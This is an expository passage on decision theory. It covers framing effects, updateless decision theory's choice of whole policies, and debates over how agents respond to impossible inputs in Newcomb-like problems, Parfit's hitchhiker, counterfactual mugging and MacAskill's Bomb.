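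Blume and colleagues represent "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests. If AX contains the statement that each is true exactly when the other is, the agent must treat them alike. Otherwise he may prefer surgery given one test and radiation given the other, without violating any axiom of the theory.

The central axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs of equal length, paired off. If the two lists lead to the same primitive choices in every case AX allows, perhaps in a different order, then the agent cannot weakly prefer the first list's program in every pair and strictly prefer it in one of them. For agents who can compare any two programs, Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation holds if and only if the agent acts as though maximising expected utility, with some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. A stronger form of the axiom gives a similar result for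 agents who cannot compare every pair, but representing their preferences may require several probability or utility functions. The states and outcomes are part of the representation and are generally not unique.

So far, the agent can miss the connection between "live" and "die" but must still recognise every equivalence of pure logic. He has to see, for example, that "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is equivalent to

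$$\neg\big((\neg t_1 \wedge \neg t_3) \vee (\neg t_2 \wedge \neg t_3)\big).$$

Blume and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing a state to be any assignment of "true" or "false" to a finite list of tests, even one that makes both t and "not t" true. Their theorems still hold with small changes.

In this version, unlike the standard one, contradictory tests can matter to the agent. When states must be logically consistent, any test that contradicts AX is null, which means that the agent doesn't care what a program does if the test comes out true. The agent's preferences therefore can't distinguish the never-payer in town from the two-boxer facing a full box. With the looser states, one state can make the first description true and another can make the second true. The agent can then prefer "Don't Pay" given one and "take both" given the other, much as a program can respond differently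 to two impossible inputs.

### When sensitivity to wording is a defect

A drawback of distinguishing equivalent descriptions is that an agent may choose differently in what is really the same problem. In the cancer experiment, the share choosing radiation differed by 26 percentage points between groups that had received the same information in different words. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of the people would have changed their choice with the wording. Whoever writes the leaflet then has some control over which treatment people choose, without giving them new information.

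Here the sensitivity is a defect, because anyone can subtract 90 from 100. The defect is even clearer if the agent knows that two descriptions are equivalent and still reacts to them differently. Lipman says some people count such behaviour as a framing effect, but he models only the effects that come from failing to notice an equivalence.

A person who takes the $100 because he cannot work out the 10,000th digit of √2 has made no comparable mistake. Checking takes time, and the calculation may be worth less than the $100 he stands to gain. The arithmetic argument above shows that, for a sufficiently rich language, every program with more than one response is sensitive to wording in some cases. A reasonable standard therefore depends on what the agent can work out. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) makes a similar point about models of knowledge, where treating equivalent claims alike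 is one form of logical omniscience. It describes the task as balancing idealisation against the agent's logical abilities.

Recent models differ on where wording enters a choice. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a decision problem specifies which options are available and which are framed, and framing an option can only raise its perceived value. Different framings are therefore different problems by definition, and the analyst needs to observe choices under every framing. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026), wording instead changes how an agent derives a ranking of propositions from a ranking of complete outcomes. For example, the agent might compare two propositions by their best outcomes or by their worst. The paper applies this idea to Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease affecting 600 people, where preferences reverse when the options are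 described in terms of deaths instead of survival. *Framing Matters* (2026) treats similar sensitivity to wording in language models as a fault to correct.

For a perfect predictor, the wording matters most when the input is impossible. A hitchhiker might refuse to pay when his input is "you are in town" but pay when it is "it is false that you are not in town". Whether the driver takes him then depends on which sentence she uses to predict him. If she leaves him in the desert, he never receives either sentence, so nothing that happens to him shows which was the right one. Leong's construction merges the two sentences into one input, so it excludes this hitchhiker, as it does the one who pays only in daylight. This is reasonable when the equivalence is as simple as a double negation. But the fact-derivation algorithm is also a program, and if inputs can include arbitrary arithmetic, it cannot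 merge every equivalent pair and still distinguish the town from the desert.

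## Policies that cover observations which never occur

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses a whole policy at once, including its responses to observations that never occur. When there is a perfect predictor, the policy itself makes some of these observations impossible.

### Choosing the output of a program

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the theory from the point of view of a decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. Running S doesn't help it choose Y, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

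Dai compares outputs by their consequences, beginning with those for other computations. Suppose a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X. If S returns Y instead of Z, P receives Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of P's run. The choice can also affect a program that never calls S, such as one that uses another subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or just the first bit of it.

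The physical world is also a program, and it calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. An agent who is unsure which world it lives in has a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. An execution history records how one of these programs runs, and a utility function U gives a value to each combination of histories.

The agent usually cannot work out exactly what would follow from each output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates the probabilities. He does not say how the subroutine works, and he calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, writes the intuition as a function M. Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs run as the sequence of histories E describes, if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The expected utility of returning Y is

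$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E),$$

and the agent returns the output with the highest value.

In most decision theories, the agent would first update on X by discarding the worlds that X rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Here the agent does not update, and uses X only to identify which of the program's outputs it is choosing. A world program that never gives S the input X therefore stays in the sum. It affects the choice if it depends on S's output for X in some other way, such as through a prediction. Otherwise, it adds the same amount to every option and does not affect the choice.

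An agent like this can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the program outputs the probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the colour that came up. In the run he prints, the first two balls are red, and the best predictions for the first three draws are 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, the same as if the program had updated. This is because the output for the input "one red ball so far" affects only the orderings that begin with red, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of those.

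### From single outputs to whole policies

LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* uses a coin toss to illustrate a fault in the 2009 version. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent thinks it would answer $20 to tails with probability p, regardless of what it now answers to heads. Asking for $20 is then worth 20p dollars on average, and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − p). If p is below one third, the agent asks for $10, and it would reason the same way on seeing tails. Each answer is the best one given the other, but the agent collects $10 when it could have had $20 by asking for $20 in both cases.

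Dai repaired this in February 2010 by having the agent choose all its outputs together. In McAllister's notation, f is a function from inputs to outputs, in other words a policy. M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements f, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E).$$

If f\* is the best policy, the agent returns f\*(X) when it receives X. The search for f\* does not use X, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to repeat the search. In the coin example, always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing.

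### Four policies for two boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the world program calls S twice. The first call uses the input "full" and represents the prediction. If S returns "take B alone", the program puts the million in box B; otherwise it leaves B empty. The second call uses the true state of the box as input, and the program pays out according to S's response. With a perfect predictor, M assigns probability 1 to a single history for each policy.

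| Policy | On "full" | On "empty" | Impossible input | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | take B alone | take B alone | "empty" | $1,000,000 |
| f₂ | take B alone | take both | "empty" | $1,000,000 |
| f₃ | take both | take B alone | "full" | $0 |
| f₄ | take both | take both | "full" | $1,000 |

Agents with policies f₃ and f₄ miss the million because of how they would respond to "full", an input they never receive. Their box is empty, and "full" occurs only as the argument of the predictor's calculation. No one has to suppose that a two-boxer is looking at a full box.

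The same is true of the 2009 version, even for an agent that has just received the input "full". The agent works out how the world program runs if S returns "take both" on that input, and finds that B is empty. This leads to no contradiction, because the agent does not separately assume that B is full.

The formula ranks f₁ and f₂ equally, since they differ only in how they respond to an input that is impossible under both. A small chance of error would break the tie. If the predictor sometimes left B empty by mistake, f₂ would collect $1,000 on those occasions and f₁ would collect nothing.

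### Why the agent must not update first

Choosing a policy is not enough if the agent chooses it after updating on what it has seen. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues prefer the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection". Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent responds to a full box. Before looking, the agent expects $990,010 from f₂ and $11,000 from f₄. After it sees a full box and updates, f₂ is worth $1,000,000 and f₄ is worth $1,001,000, so the agent switches to taking both boxes. If the predictor is perfect, the comparison after updating is undefined, because a full box has probability zero under f₄.

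The hitchhiker's case is similar. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, draws such problems as game trees with an extra kind of branching point, where the branch taken depends on the player's strategy for some later point, whether or not the player ever reaches that point. In his version of the hitchhiker story, staying in the desert is worth 0, reaching town is worth 10, and paying costs 1, so the tree's three endings are worth 9, 10 and 0. A player who takes for granted that he has reached town compares 9 with 10 and keeps his money. But no strategy leads to the ending worth 10, since a player who would keep his money never gets to town. Averaged over the whole tree, paying is worth 9 and not paying is worth 0.

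Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who updates on what she sees and follows evidential decision theory would pay for a blindfold, because she knows that seeing the box will lead her to make a choice that leaves her poorer. This is odd because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An agent who has settled her whole policy in advance has no use for the blindfold, because looking at the box does not change the policy.

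### A rule that consults both responses

Under the usual rule, how the agent would respond to seeing box B empty never affects whether the agent gets the million. It does under a different rule, where the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent would take B alone whether B is seen to be full or empty.

To follow this rule, the predictor needs two facts about the agent's program, and neither depends on what she puts in the box. Under the rule that Arbital found impossible to follow, she had to match whatever the agent ended up doing.

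| Policy | On "full" | On "empty" | Impossible input | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | take B alone | take B alone | "empty" | $1,000,000 |
| f₂ | take B alone | take both | "full" | $1,000 |
| f₃ | take both | take B alone | "full" | $0 |
| f₄ | take both | take both | "full" | $1,000 |

Only f₁ now wins the million. It differs from f₂ only in its response to "empty", and that difference is worth $999,000. An agent with policy f₁ wins because of how it would respond to an empty box, an input that is impossible for it.

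An agent who follows this entry leaves $1,000 behind and gains nothing, but with a perfect predictor this never happens. If the predictor misjudged 1% of agents, one f₁ agent in a hundred would find B empty and leave the $1,000. This would cost the policy $10 on average, and its expected payoff would still be $990,000, compared with $11,000 for f₄.

The fault in the 2009 version can cost the agent the million here. If the agent expects to take both on seeing a full box, the box will be empty whatever its response to "empty" is, so taking both on seeing an empty box gains $1,000. If it expects to take both on seeing an empty box, its response to a full one makes no difference, because the response to "empty" has already ruled out the million. An agent that settles its outputs one at a time can therefore end up with f₄ and $1,000, and it would not get more by changing either response on its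 own.

### Threats that never arrive

A good response makes a welcome situation possible in these stories, but it can also make an unwelcome one impossible, as in a problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A computer program trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly has written a virus that, if released, will cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the program wires her $100 million within a day. She is very averse to risk and releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the program will pay.

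A program with the policy "pay" receives the demand and loses $100 million. One with the policy "refuse" never receives it and loses nothing, so for this program the demand is an impossible input. Causal decision theory recommends paying, because once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. This comparison takes the demand's arrival as given, although whether the demand arrives depends on the program's policy.

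Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher predicts imperfectly. Suppose the loss is exactly $150 million and she always releases the virus against programs that pay. Refusing is then better as long as she mistakenly releases it against fewer than two thirds of the programs that refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case in which one input represents two situations. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the trading program $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program will pay her $100 million if it receives a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. She explains all this in the message but does not say whether there is a scandal.

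The message is a possible input for both kinds of program, but "message and no scandal" is a possible situation only for a program that pays, and "message and scandal" only for one that refuses. An evidential reasoner that has received the message compares losing $100 million if it pays with losing $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. Comparing the two policies, rather than the two actions after the message arrives, gives a very different result.

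| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay on receiving the message | message arrives; lose $100 million | no message; lose $150 million | $100.2 million |
| refuse on receiving the message | no message; lose nothing | message arrives; lose $150 million | $0.6 million |

A policy needs only one entry for the message, whichever situation the message represents. Paying cannot prevent a scandal, and the program that pays loses $100 million whenever there is none.

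### Counterfactual mugging

UDT also covers inputs that are possible but do not arrive. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Nesov. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads.

Dai writes this as a short world program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that gives on heads ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, so its expected balance is

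$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}100) = 5{,}050 \text{ dollars}.$$

An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, so its expected balance is $100. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, giving is the better policy as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts "give" by more than one percentage point.

After tails, S never receives the input "heads", but it could have, because the coin decides which input arrives and both are possible under either policy. We can therefore ask what the agent would have done on heads as an ordinary counterfactual question, without contradiction. The formula is the same for impossible inputs and for inputs that merely don't occur, because the response to either can affect the total through a prediction.

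The case for a policy is stronger when agents who would violate it never face the observation it covers. If the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem is perfect, no two-boxer ever gets $1,001,000, so nobody can point to an agent who did better by taking both boxes. But in counterfactual mugging, a refuser who sees heads keeps $100 that a giver loses. Someone could therefore accept one-boxing in front of a full box and still think it irrational to give Omega the money.

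According to LessWrong, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse once they have seen heads, although both would have agreed earlier. An evidential agent would agree at any time before the coin is revealed. A causal agent would agree only before Omega has examined it, because afterwards its choice can no longer cause the prediction. This assumes the agent is certain it is not the simulation Omega runs to make the prediction.

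Such cases can arise without anyone announcing a prediction. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game, equivalent to counterfactual mugging, in which Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may reveal it. If she would reveal a low card, keeping a card hidden shows that it is high, so what she would do with a low card affects how well she does with a high one. An agent who follows UDT can keep the card hidden in both cases.

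### Where the impossible situation went

In *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong argues that UDT avoids the problem of impossible situations because it maps inputs, rather than situations, to outputs. It models situations separately, through the mathematical intuition. Its predictors likewise predict what an agent does on receiving an input that represents a situation.

Dai's code supports this reading. In the program for counterfactual mugging, the function representing Omega's prediction takes two arguments, the agent's program S and the string "heads". The program would work the same way if no agent of that kind could ever see heads. However, Dai does not discuss impossible inputs in the post, and "heads" is a possible input. Leong says that UDT makes this move without explaining or justifying it.

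UDT differs from Leong's own construction in where it puts the rules of the story. His hitchhiker learns them from an oracle, as part of the input. In UDT, as Leong notes, the input contains only real observations, and the agent's knowledge of how the driver works belongs to the mathematical intuition, so an input no longer has to include a rule that refers to that same input. But whoever writes the world program must still define the driver's prediction. If they wrote that the driver predicts "what the hitchhiker does in town", the old contradiction would return for a hitchhiker who never pays, and neither of UDT's formulas would remove it. A reader who debated the point with Leong concluded that something is wrong with the hitchhiker story as Leong understood it, and that UDT cannot handle it either. This is fair if it means that the formulas do not repair a badly posed story, but they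 can handle the story once the world program gives the driver an input to consult.

McAllister defines the agent's list of inputs as those that the algorithm "might receive". This has to mean inputs that it might receive for all the agent knows before choosing a policy. An agent that already knew its policy was f₁ might leave "empty" off the list. It would then lack an entry required by the rule that consults both responses. *Embedded Agency* similarly warns that UDT makes sense only if an earlier self can foresee every possible situation. The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two possible outputs, two inputs give 4 policies, and the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits give 2¹⁰²⁴.

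### Payoffs that depend only on responses

The expected utility EU(f) is a property of a policy, and many different programs can implement the same policy. If f is to have a single payoff, all those programs have to receive it. Write f_S for the policy that program S implements, and V(S) for the expected payoff of an agent that runs S. The condition is

$$f_S = f_{S'} \;\Rightarrow\; V(S) = V(S').$$

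The transparent Newcomb problem meets this condition under both rules for filling the box, as do the hitchhiker story, the two blackmail problems and counterfactual mugging. In each, the predictor may study the agent's source code as closely as she likes, provided she uses it only to find out how the agent responds.

A driver who takes only passengers whose programs have an even number of lines breaks the condition, so her problem falls outside UDT's scope as Leong defines it. A predictor who rewards programs for running quickly breaks it too. An agent can still apply the formula to such problems, but the formula treats the agent's code as fixed. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent's program has an even number of lines. No response affects the contents of the box, so the best policy is to take both boxes whatever the agent sees. This is good advice for a program that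 already exists, but a programmer who knew the rule would do better to add a line if the program had an odd number.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar distinction to defend Newcomb's problem against the charge that it rewards irrational people. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for how they reach their decisions, for example if a predictor pays people for choosing by alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, and any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They argue that it is much more plausible to say that agents can't control their decision procedure than to say that they can't control their actions.

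It can be hard to tell whether a problem meets the condition, because a payoff may be correlated with a choice without depending on it. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. AlephNeil treats the lesion as having written part of the agent's program before the agent could control it. He says that UDT discards the correlation between lesion and choice, and therefore recommends smoking. One commenter thought this looked like cheating, since it changes the problem to get the right answer. The objection has some merit, because the lesion in the problem influences what people choose, and an agent who is free to select any policy is not under that influence.

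## Whether the question makes sense

Theorists disagree about whether a policy's entry for an impossible input describes what the agent would do in the corresponding situation, and about whether there is any fact about what the agent would do there.

### Leong and Nesov on "meaningless"

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong wrote that asking what an agent would do in an impossible situation is meaningless, but asking what it would do given an impossible input is meaningful. On this view, instead of asking what a never-payer would do in town, we can ask what his program returns for the observations that end in town.

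Nesov found this misleading because the input represents the situation, so working out the response to the input is a way of reasoning about the situation. He thought that an idea could be badly confused without being meaningless, and that Leong had shown at most that this one was unclear, since Leong then went on to clarify it.

Leong conceded that the word may have been too strong. He had meant that all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so asking about them is "of limited use". The two agree that the driver can get an answer, but disagree about whether it answers the original question. Leong later described his method as asking a slightly different question.

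The difference matters for the hitchhiker who pays only in daylight, because "What would he do in town?" has no single answer until someone specifies the hour. This is a reason to keep the two questions apart, but a weak reason to call one of them meaningless, because ordinary questions are often incomplete in the same way. For example, what a man would do if it rained may depend on how hard it rained.

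### Whether being somewhere shows that it is possible

Leong had also suggested that a person who is in a situation must be in a possible one. Nesov denied that an agent can always draw this conclusion. Suppose the driver works out how a hitchhiker would think in town. The hitchhiker in her reasoning has the same observations as a real one would, and he cannot tell from them whether the situation is possible. If he always concludes that it is, he will do so in her reasoning too, where the conclusion may be false.

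Such an error can leave a person worse off. Suppose a hitchhiker would think, once in town, that his being there is settled and he may as well keep his money. A driver who predicts him perfectly will refuse him the ride because of that thought, even though it occurs only in the driver's reasoning about him.

Nesov added that calling this kind of reasoning meaningless does not stop other people from doing it. If the driver asks what a man would do in a place he cannot reach, and acts on her answer, the man has a reason to care about that answer. An agent that understands this can also try to make a situation possible or impossible by how it would respond there. For example, the trading program that refuses to pay a perfect blackmailer makes her demand impossible.

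### A function that nobody runs

Nesov later defended a more general version of his view against Said Achmiz, another LessWrong contributor, in the comments on the 2021 post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Achmiz argued that whatever is happening to him is real by definition, and therefore possible, so the idea of an agent in an impossible situation made no sense to him. Nesov answered that "seeing it happen" is part of what goes on when the agent's program runs on certain observations, whether or not those observations are true. If we ask how Achmiz would react to the sky turning green, the Achmiz in the question sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that the sky is green.

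Some of this disagreement was about the meaning of "impossible". Nesov calls a situation impossible if it does not happen under the policy the agent actually follows, and he also applies the word to very improbable events. By this standard, when someone chooses $10 over $5, taking the $5 was impossible. Achmiz thought this usage could only cause confusion. In the stricter sense, a situation is impossible if its description implies a contradiction, and the description of a green sky certainly does not.

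The rest of the exchange was about whether someone has a response to a situation that never happens. Achmiz said that if something never happens, he never responds to it, so his response is nothing. To avoid the word "you", Nesov turned to a function f that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. The function is pure, meaning its output depends only on its input, and total, meaning it has an output for every input. Suppose that f("green sky") = 0 and that nobody ever runs f on that text. Nesov said the value is still 0, not 1 or nothing. Achmiz replied that a function that is never called never returns anything, so it is wrong to say either that it will return 0 or that it will return 1.

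Both can be right. The value of f at "green sky" is a mathematical fact and has no date or place. Evaluating f is an event, in which a machine receives the text at a particular time and produces an output. Suppose f is 1 for texts that begin with "b" and 0 for all others. Its value at "green sky" is then 0, even if nobody runs f on that text and so no machine returns 0 for it.

Someone might object that a reader who sees this has just evaluated f in his head. Nesov partly accepts this, allowing that a proof that the value is 0 is arguably evidence that an evaluation took place. But he notes that one can prove that f("green sky") equals g("blue sky"), for some other function g, without finding out either value. Achmiz had asked how anything could be sensitive to the value of f without running f. A predictor who pays out if and only if the two values match would be an example, because she needs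 only a proof that they match.

A predictor therefore needs the value. The driver may learn it by running a copy of the hitchhiker's program, but she runs it in the desert. Achmiz correctly observes that a hitchhiker who never pays never responds to anything in town, but this makes no difference to the driver.

Achmiz did allow one question about events that never happen, namely how he would respond if they did. He insisted only that the answer treat the event as really happening. This works for a green sky, which could occur, but not for a never-payer in town with a perfect driver, because treating his presence there as real brings back the contradiction. The value is still available in that case, although the ordinary counterfactual question no longer works.

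Nesov's argument also depends on the agent being like f. A program that ran forever on the input "green sky" would have no value for that input, which is why he stipulates a total function. He suspected that Achmiz did not really accept the comparison between a person and an algorithm. Someone who rejects that comparison can agree with everything Nesov says about f and still doubt that there is any fact about how they themselves would respond to an impossible input.

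### A program with a false history

Another participant in the discussion offered a case where an agent does receive an impossible input. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds. A tit-for-tat program cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose the program reads a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. It cooperates in the next round, because the opponent cooperated in the last one.

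No tit-for-tat program could have played those 100 rounds, so whoever started the program must have given it a false record. The situation that the record describes is impossible, but anyone can type in the record, and the program's response to it is an ordinary event. So an input that represents an impossible situation can still arrive. For example, a forger could give a never-payer the town input, although a perfect driver would not.

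Achmiz objected that the program had not observed this history, only that it apparently happened. He thought the example raised the better question of when an agent should suspect that what it seems to know is false. An agent that never does will be easy to fool. A more reflective program might notice that 100 defections were out of character and conclude that someone had tampered with its memory.

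This complicates prediction by false report. A tester who shows the reflective program a forged record learns how it responds to that record. If the program suspects a forgery, its response may differ from the one it would give to a genuine history. Nesov mentions that an agent could exploit this when a predictor imagines it seeing something it knows cannot happen. If the predictor doesn't realize that the agent has noticed the impossibility, the agent can choose its response to mislead her.

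### MacAskill's bomb

The exchange between Nesov and Achmiz had started from the Bomb thought experiment, which MacAskill (2019) introduced in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict which box the agent would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

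Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed, including inside the simulation. FDT therefore recommends Left, because if the output is "Left", the simulation also takes Left and the predictor has no reason to place a bomb.

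MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring should take the action with the highest payoff. The agent can see the bomb, so the principle applies. Some theorists deny that anyone is ever certain of such facts, but MacAskill expects that a version for near-certainty would work as well.

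Schwarz makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a blackmailer who demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret. Under FDT, the victim should not pay, because people who wouldn't pay are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since avoiding the blackmail is no longer an option. Likewise, someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box knows it is there, and Schwarz thinks it absurd to disregard that knowledge.

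Nesov replies that such objections assume the described scenario is real, which is not a premise of a thought experiment for UDT. Such a thought experiment consists of a description of some observations and a question about how the agent responds to them. Depending on the response, the scenario may exist only in the predictor's reasoning. A LessWrong contributor called dxu answered Schwarz similarly, saying that the "you" in the blackmail story might be a hypothetical person, and that refusing to pay makes this very likely. Schwarz was not persuaded. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

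Schwarz has the stronger argument about whether people can be certain that they are real. If the predictor reached her conclusion by reading code, no hypothetical person is wondering whether he exists, so anyone who does wonder is real. But Nesov's position does not depend on such doubt. It only requires separating two questions. The first is which act is best for someone who really is looking at a bomb. The second is which response to that input is best, given how agents come to receive it. MacAskill's answer to the first question is clearly correct, but it does not settle the second.

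Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, argues that the second question is the right one. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should specify exactly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare under that whole process. On his view, a left-boxer who meets the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a comparison with passengers on a plane that crashed, whose choice to board we judge by what they knew at the time.

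Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on the critique, though, that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation in Bomb saw. It may have seen a bomb in Left or an empty box. Let L be the value of the agent's life in dollars, and suppose that the agent takes Left whenever no bomb is visible. The average losses are then as follows.

| Response to a visible bomb | If the simulation saw a bomb | If the simulation saw no bomb |
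|---|---|---|
| take Left | L/10²⁴ | L/10²⁴ |
| take Right | about $100 | $100/10²⁴ |

The verdict that MacAskill attacks, that the agent should take Left, depends on which input the predictor gave the simulation. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, taking Left is better unless the agent values his life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, he took Left for free, and the agent's response to a visible bomb did not affect the prediction. A bomb then appears only if the predictor erred, and Dai notes that in this case UDT recommends paying the $100, as MacAskill does.

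In either case, Bomb is improbable but not contradictory. A left-boxer has a one in a trillion trillion chance of facing the bomb, and he burns if he does. Nesov accepts this when he describes the scenario as "almost" completely unreal. Schwarz likewise specifies that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but fallible, and he told a commenter that none of his cases was impossible. If the predictor were perfect and its simulation saw a bomb, no left-boxer would ever face one, so there would be no burned left-boxer to support the objection. Nesov thinks Bomb is a bad example for explaining the idea and prefers the transparent Newcomb problem.

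### What the agent should make of it

An agent that receives an input it believes impossible cannot keep all its beliefs. A hitchhiker who thinks that the driver is a perfect predictor, that he himself never pays, and that he is now in town has to give up at least one of these beliefs, or decide that the episode is only someone's prediction. Which of these he chooses affects what he should do.

Achmiz would doubt the predictor first, because anyone looking at a bomb has better evidence for the bomb than for a dead stranger's record over a trillion trillion cases. Such records are hard to verify. A commenter on Leong's hitchhiker post calculated how many correct predictions one would have to see. By his figures, a driver who errs once in 10,000 cases has about an even chance of getting 6,932 in a row right. For MacAskill's predictor, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10²³ predictions.

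If the prediction had nothing to do with the agent's response, he should pay the $100 and live. Likewise, the hitchhiker should keep his money and the agent facing two full boxes should take both. But an agent who would reason this way on receiving the input has a policy of doing so, and a reliable predictor will detect that policy. Under UDT, the choice depends on how likely the agent thought it was, before seeing anything, that the predictor was a fraud. Suppose a fraud puts a bomb in Left half the time, regardless of the agent, and the agent values his life at $10 million. If the real predictor's simulation saw a bomb, taking Left is the better policy only if the agent's prior probability of fraud was below about 1 in 50,000.

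According to UDT, an agent who gave it a probability of one in a million should therefore take Left. Yet if he updated on seeing the bomb, he would be practically certain of fraud, since a fraud was far more likely to leave a bomb than a genuine predictor was to make an error. This seems to me the most uncomfortable form of MacAskill's case, because the agent dies for the sake of a predictor who, given his own evidence, almost certainly never existed.

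The blackmailer's fallibility matters in the same way, as a commenter pointed out to Schwarz. If ruin would cost the victim $100,000, a policy of refusing to pay $1 is better only if the chance of being blackmailed despite that policy is below about 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that FDT may recommend paying a sufficiently fallible blackmailer, but his objection requires only one highly reliable blackmailer.

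Doubting the senses has the opposite effect. If the bomb is a hallucination, Left is free, but an agent that values its life at $10 million should take Left only if the chance that the bomb is real is below 1 in 100,000. If the tit-for-tat program treats its input as a possible forgery, it can't use that input to determine its opponent's last move. It might treat the round as the first one and cooperate, which it would have done anyway. A hitchhiker who decides that he is dreaming may hand over the money because he thinks it isn't real. But then his program outputs "Pay" in response to the town input, so a driver who predicts perfectly takes him to town, where he pays real money while believing that he is dreaming.

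The hitchhiker may instead doubt that he is someone who never pays. One commenter on Leong's post thought this was the sane reaction, and that a man who finds himself in town should happily conclude that he is the paying type. If he then pays, the conclusion was true and the input was never impossible for him. The same inference is harmful when the situation is unwelcome. An agent who receives a demand from a perfect blackmailer can infer that he is the type who pays, and if he then pays, he is that type and the blackmailer has a reason to send the demand. An agent has to compare policies to decide whether to make the prediction true, because learning what the predictor must have predicted does not tell him.

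Finally, the agent may suspect that he is part of the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that predicting a human being almost perfectly would require simulating the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view, where having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was not the real participant. Causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may be the simulation, in which case one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be best.

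In Bomb, the same doubt doesn't settle what the agent should do, because whichever choice he expects to make turns out to be the better one. Suppose that the simulation saw a bomb and that the agent cares about the real person equally whether or not he is that person. If he expects to take Right, both he and his simulation see a bomb, so he has an even chance of being real, and it would be foolish to risk a life to save $100. If he expects to take Left, the real person almost never sees a bomb, so he is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left.

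An agent may also care only about himself. Dai imagined him reasoning that if he is the simulation, he will cease to exist as soon as he chooses, so only the case where he is real matters, and he should take Right. UDT cannot represent this preference, because it assigns utility to histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish agent would have wanted to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes. Dai answered that the agent had made no such commitment. Dai saw no way to call the choice of Right irrational without showing that this selfishness is a mistake. He considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, but a smaller one for AI designers, who need not build in selfish values.

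None of this applies if the predictor worked out the response without simulating anyone. A prediction from body language, or from a short proof about a program, doesn't seem to create a second mind, though some commenters suspect that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would itself be conscious. An agent who knows that his predictor simulated no one can be sure that he is real, but she has still predicted how his program responds to the input.

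## Changing the scenario so that no contradiction arises

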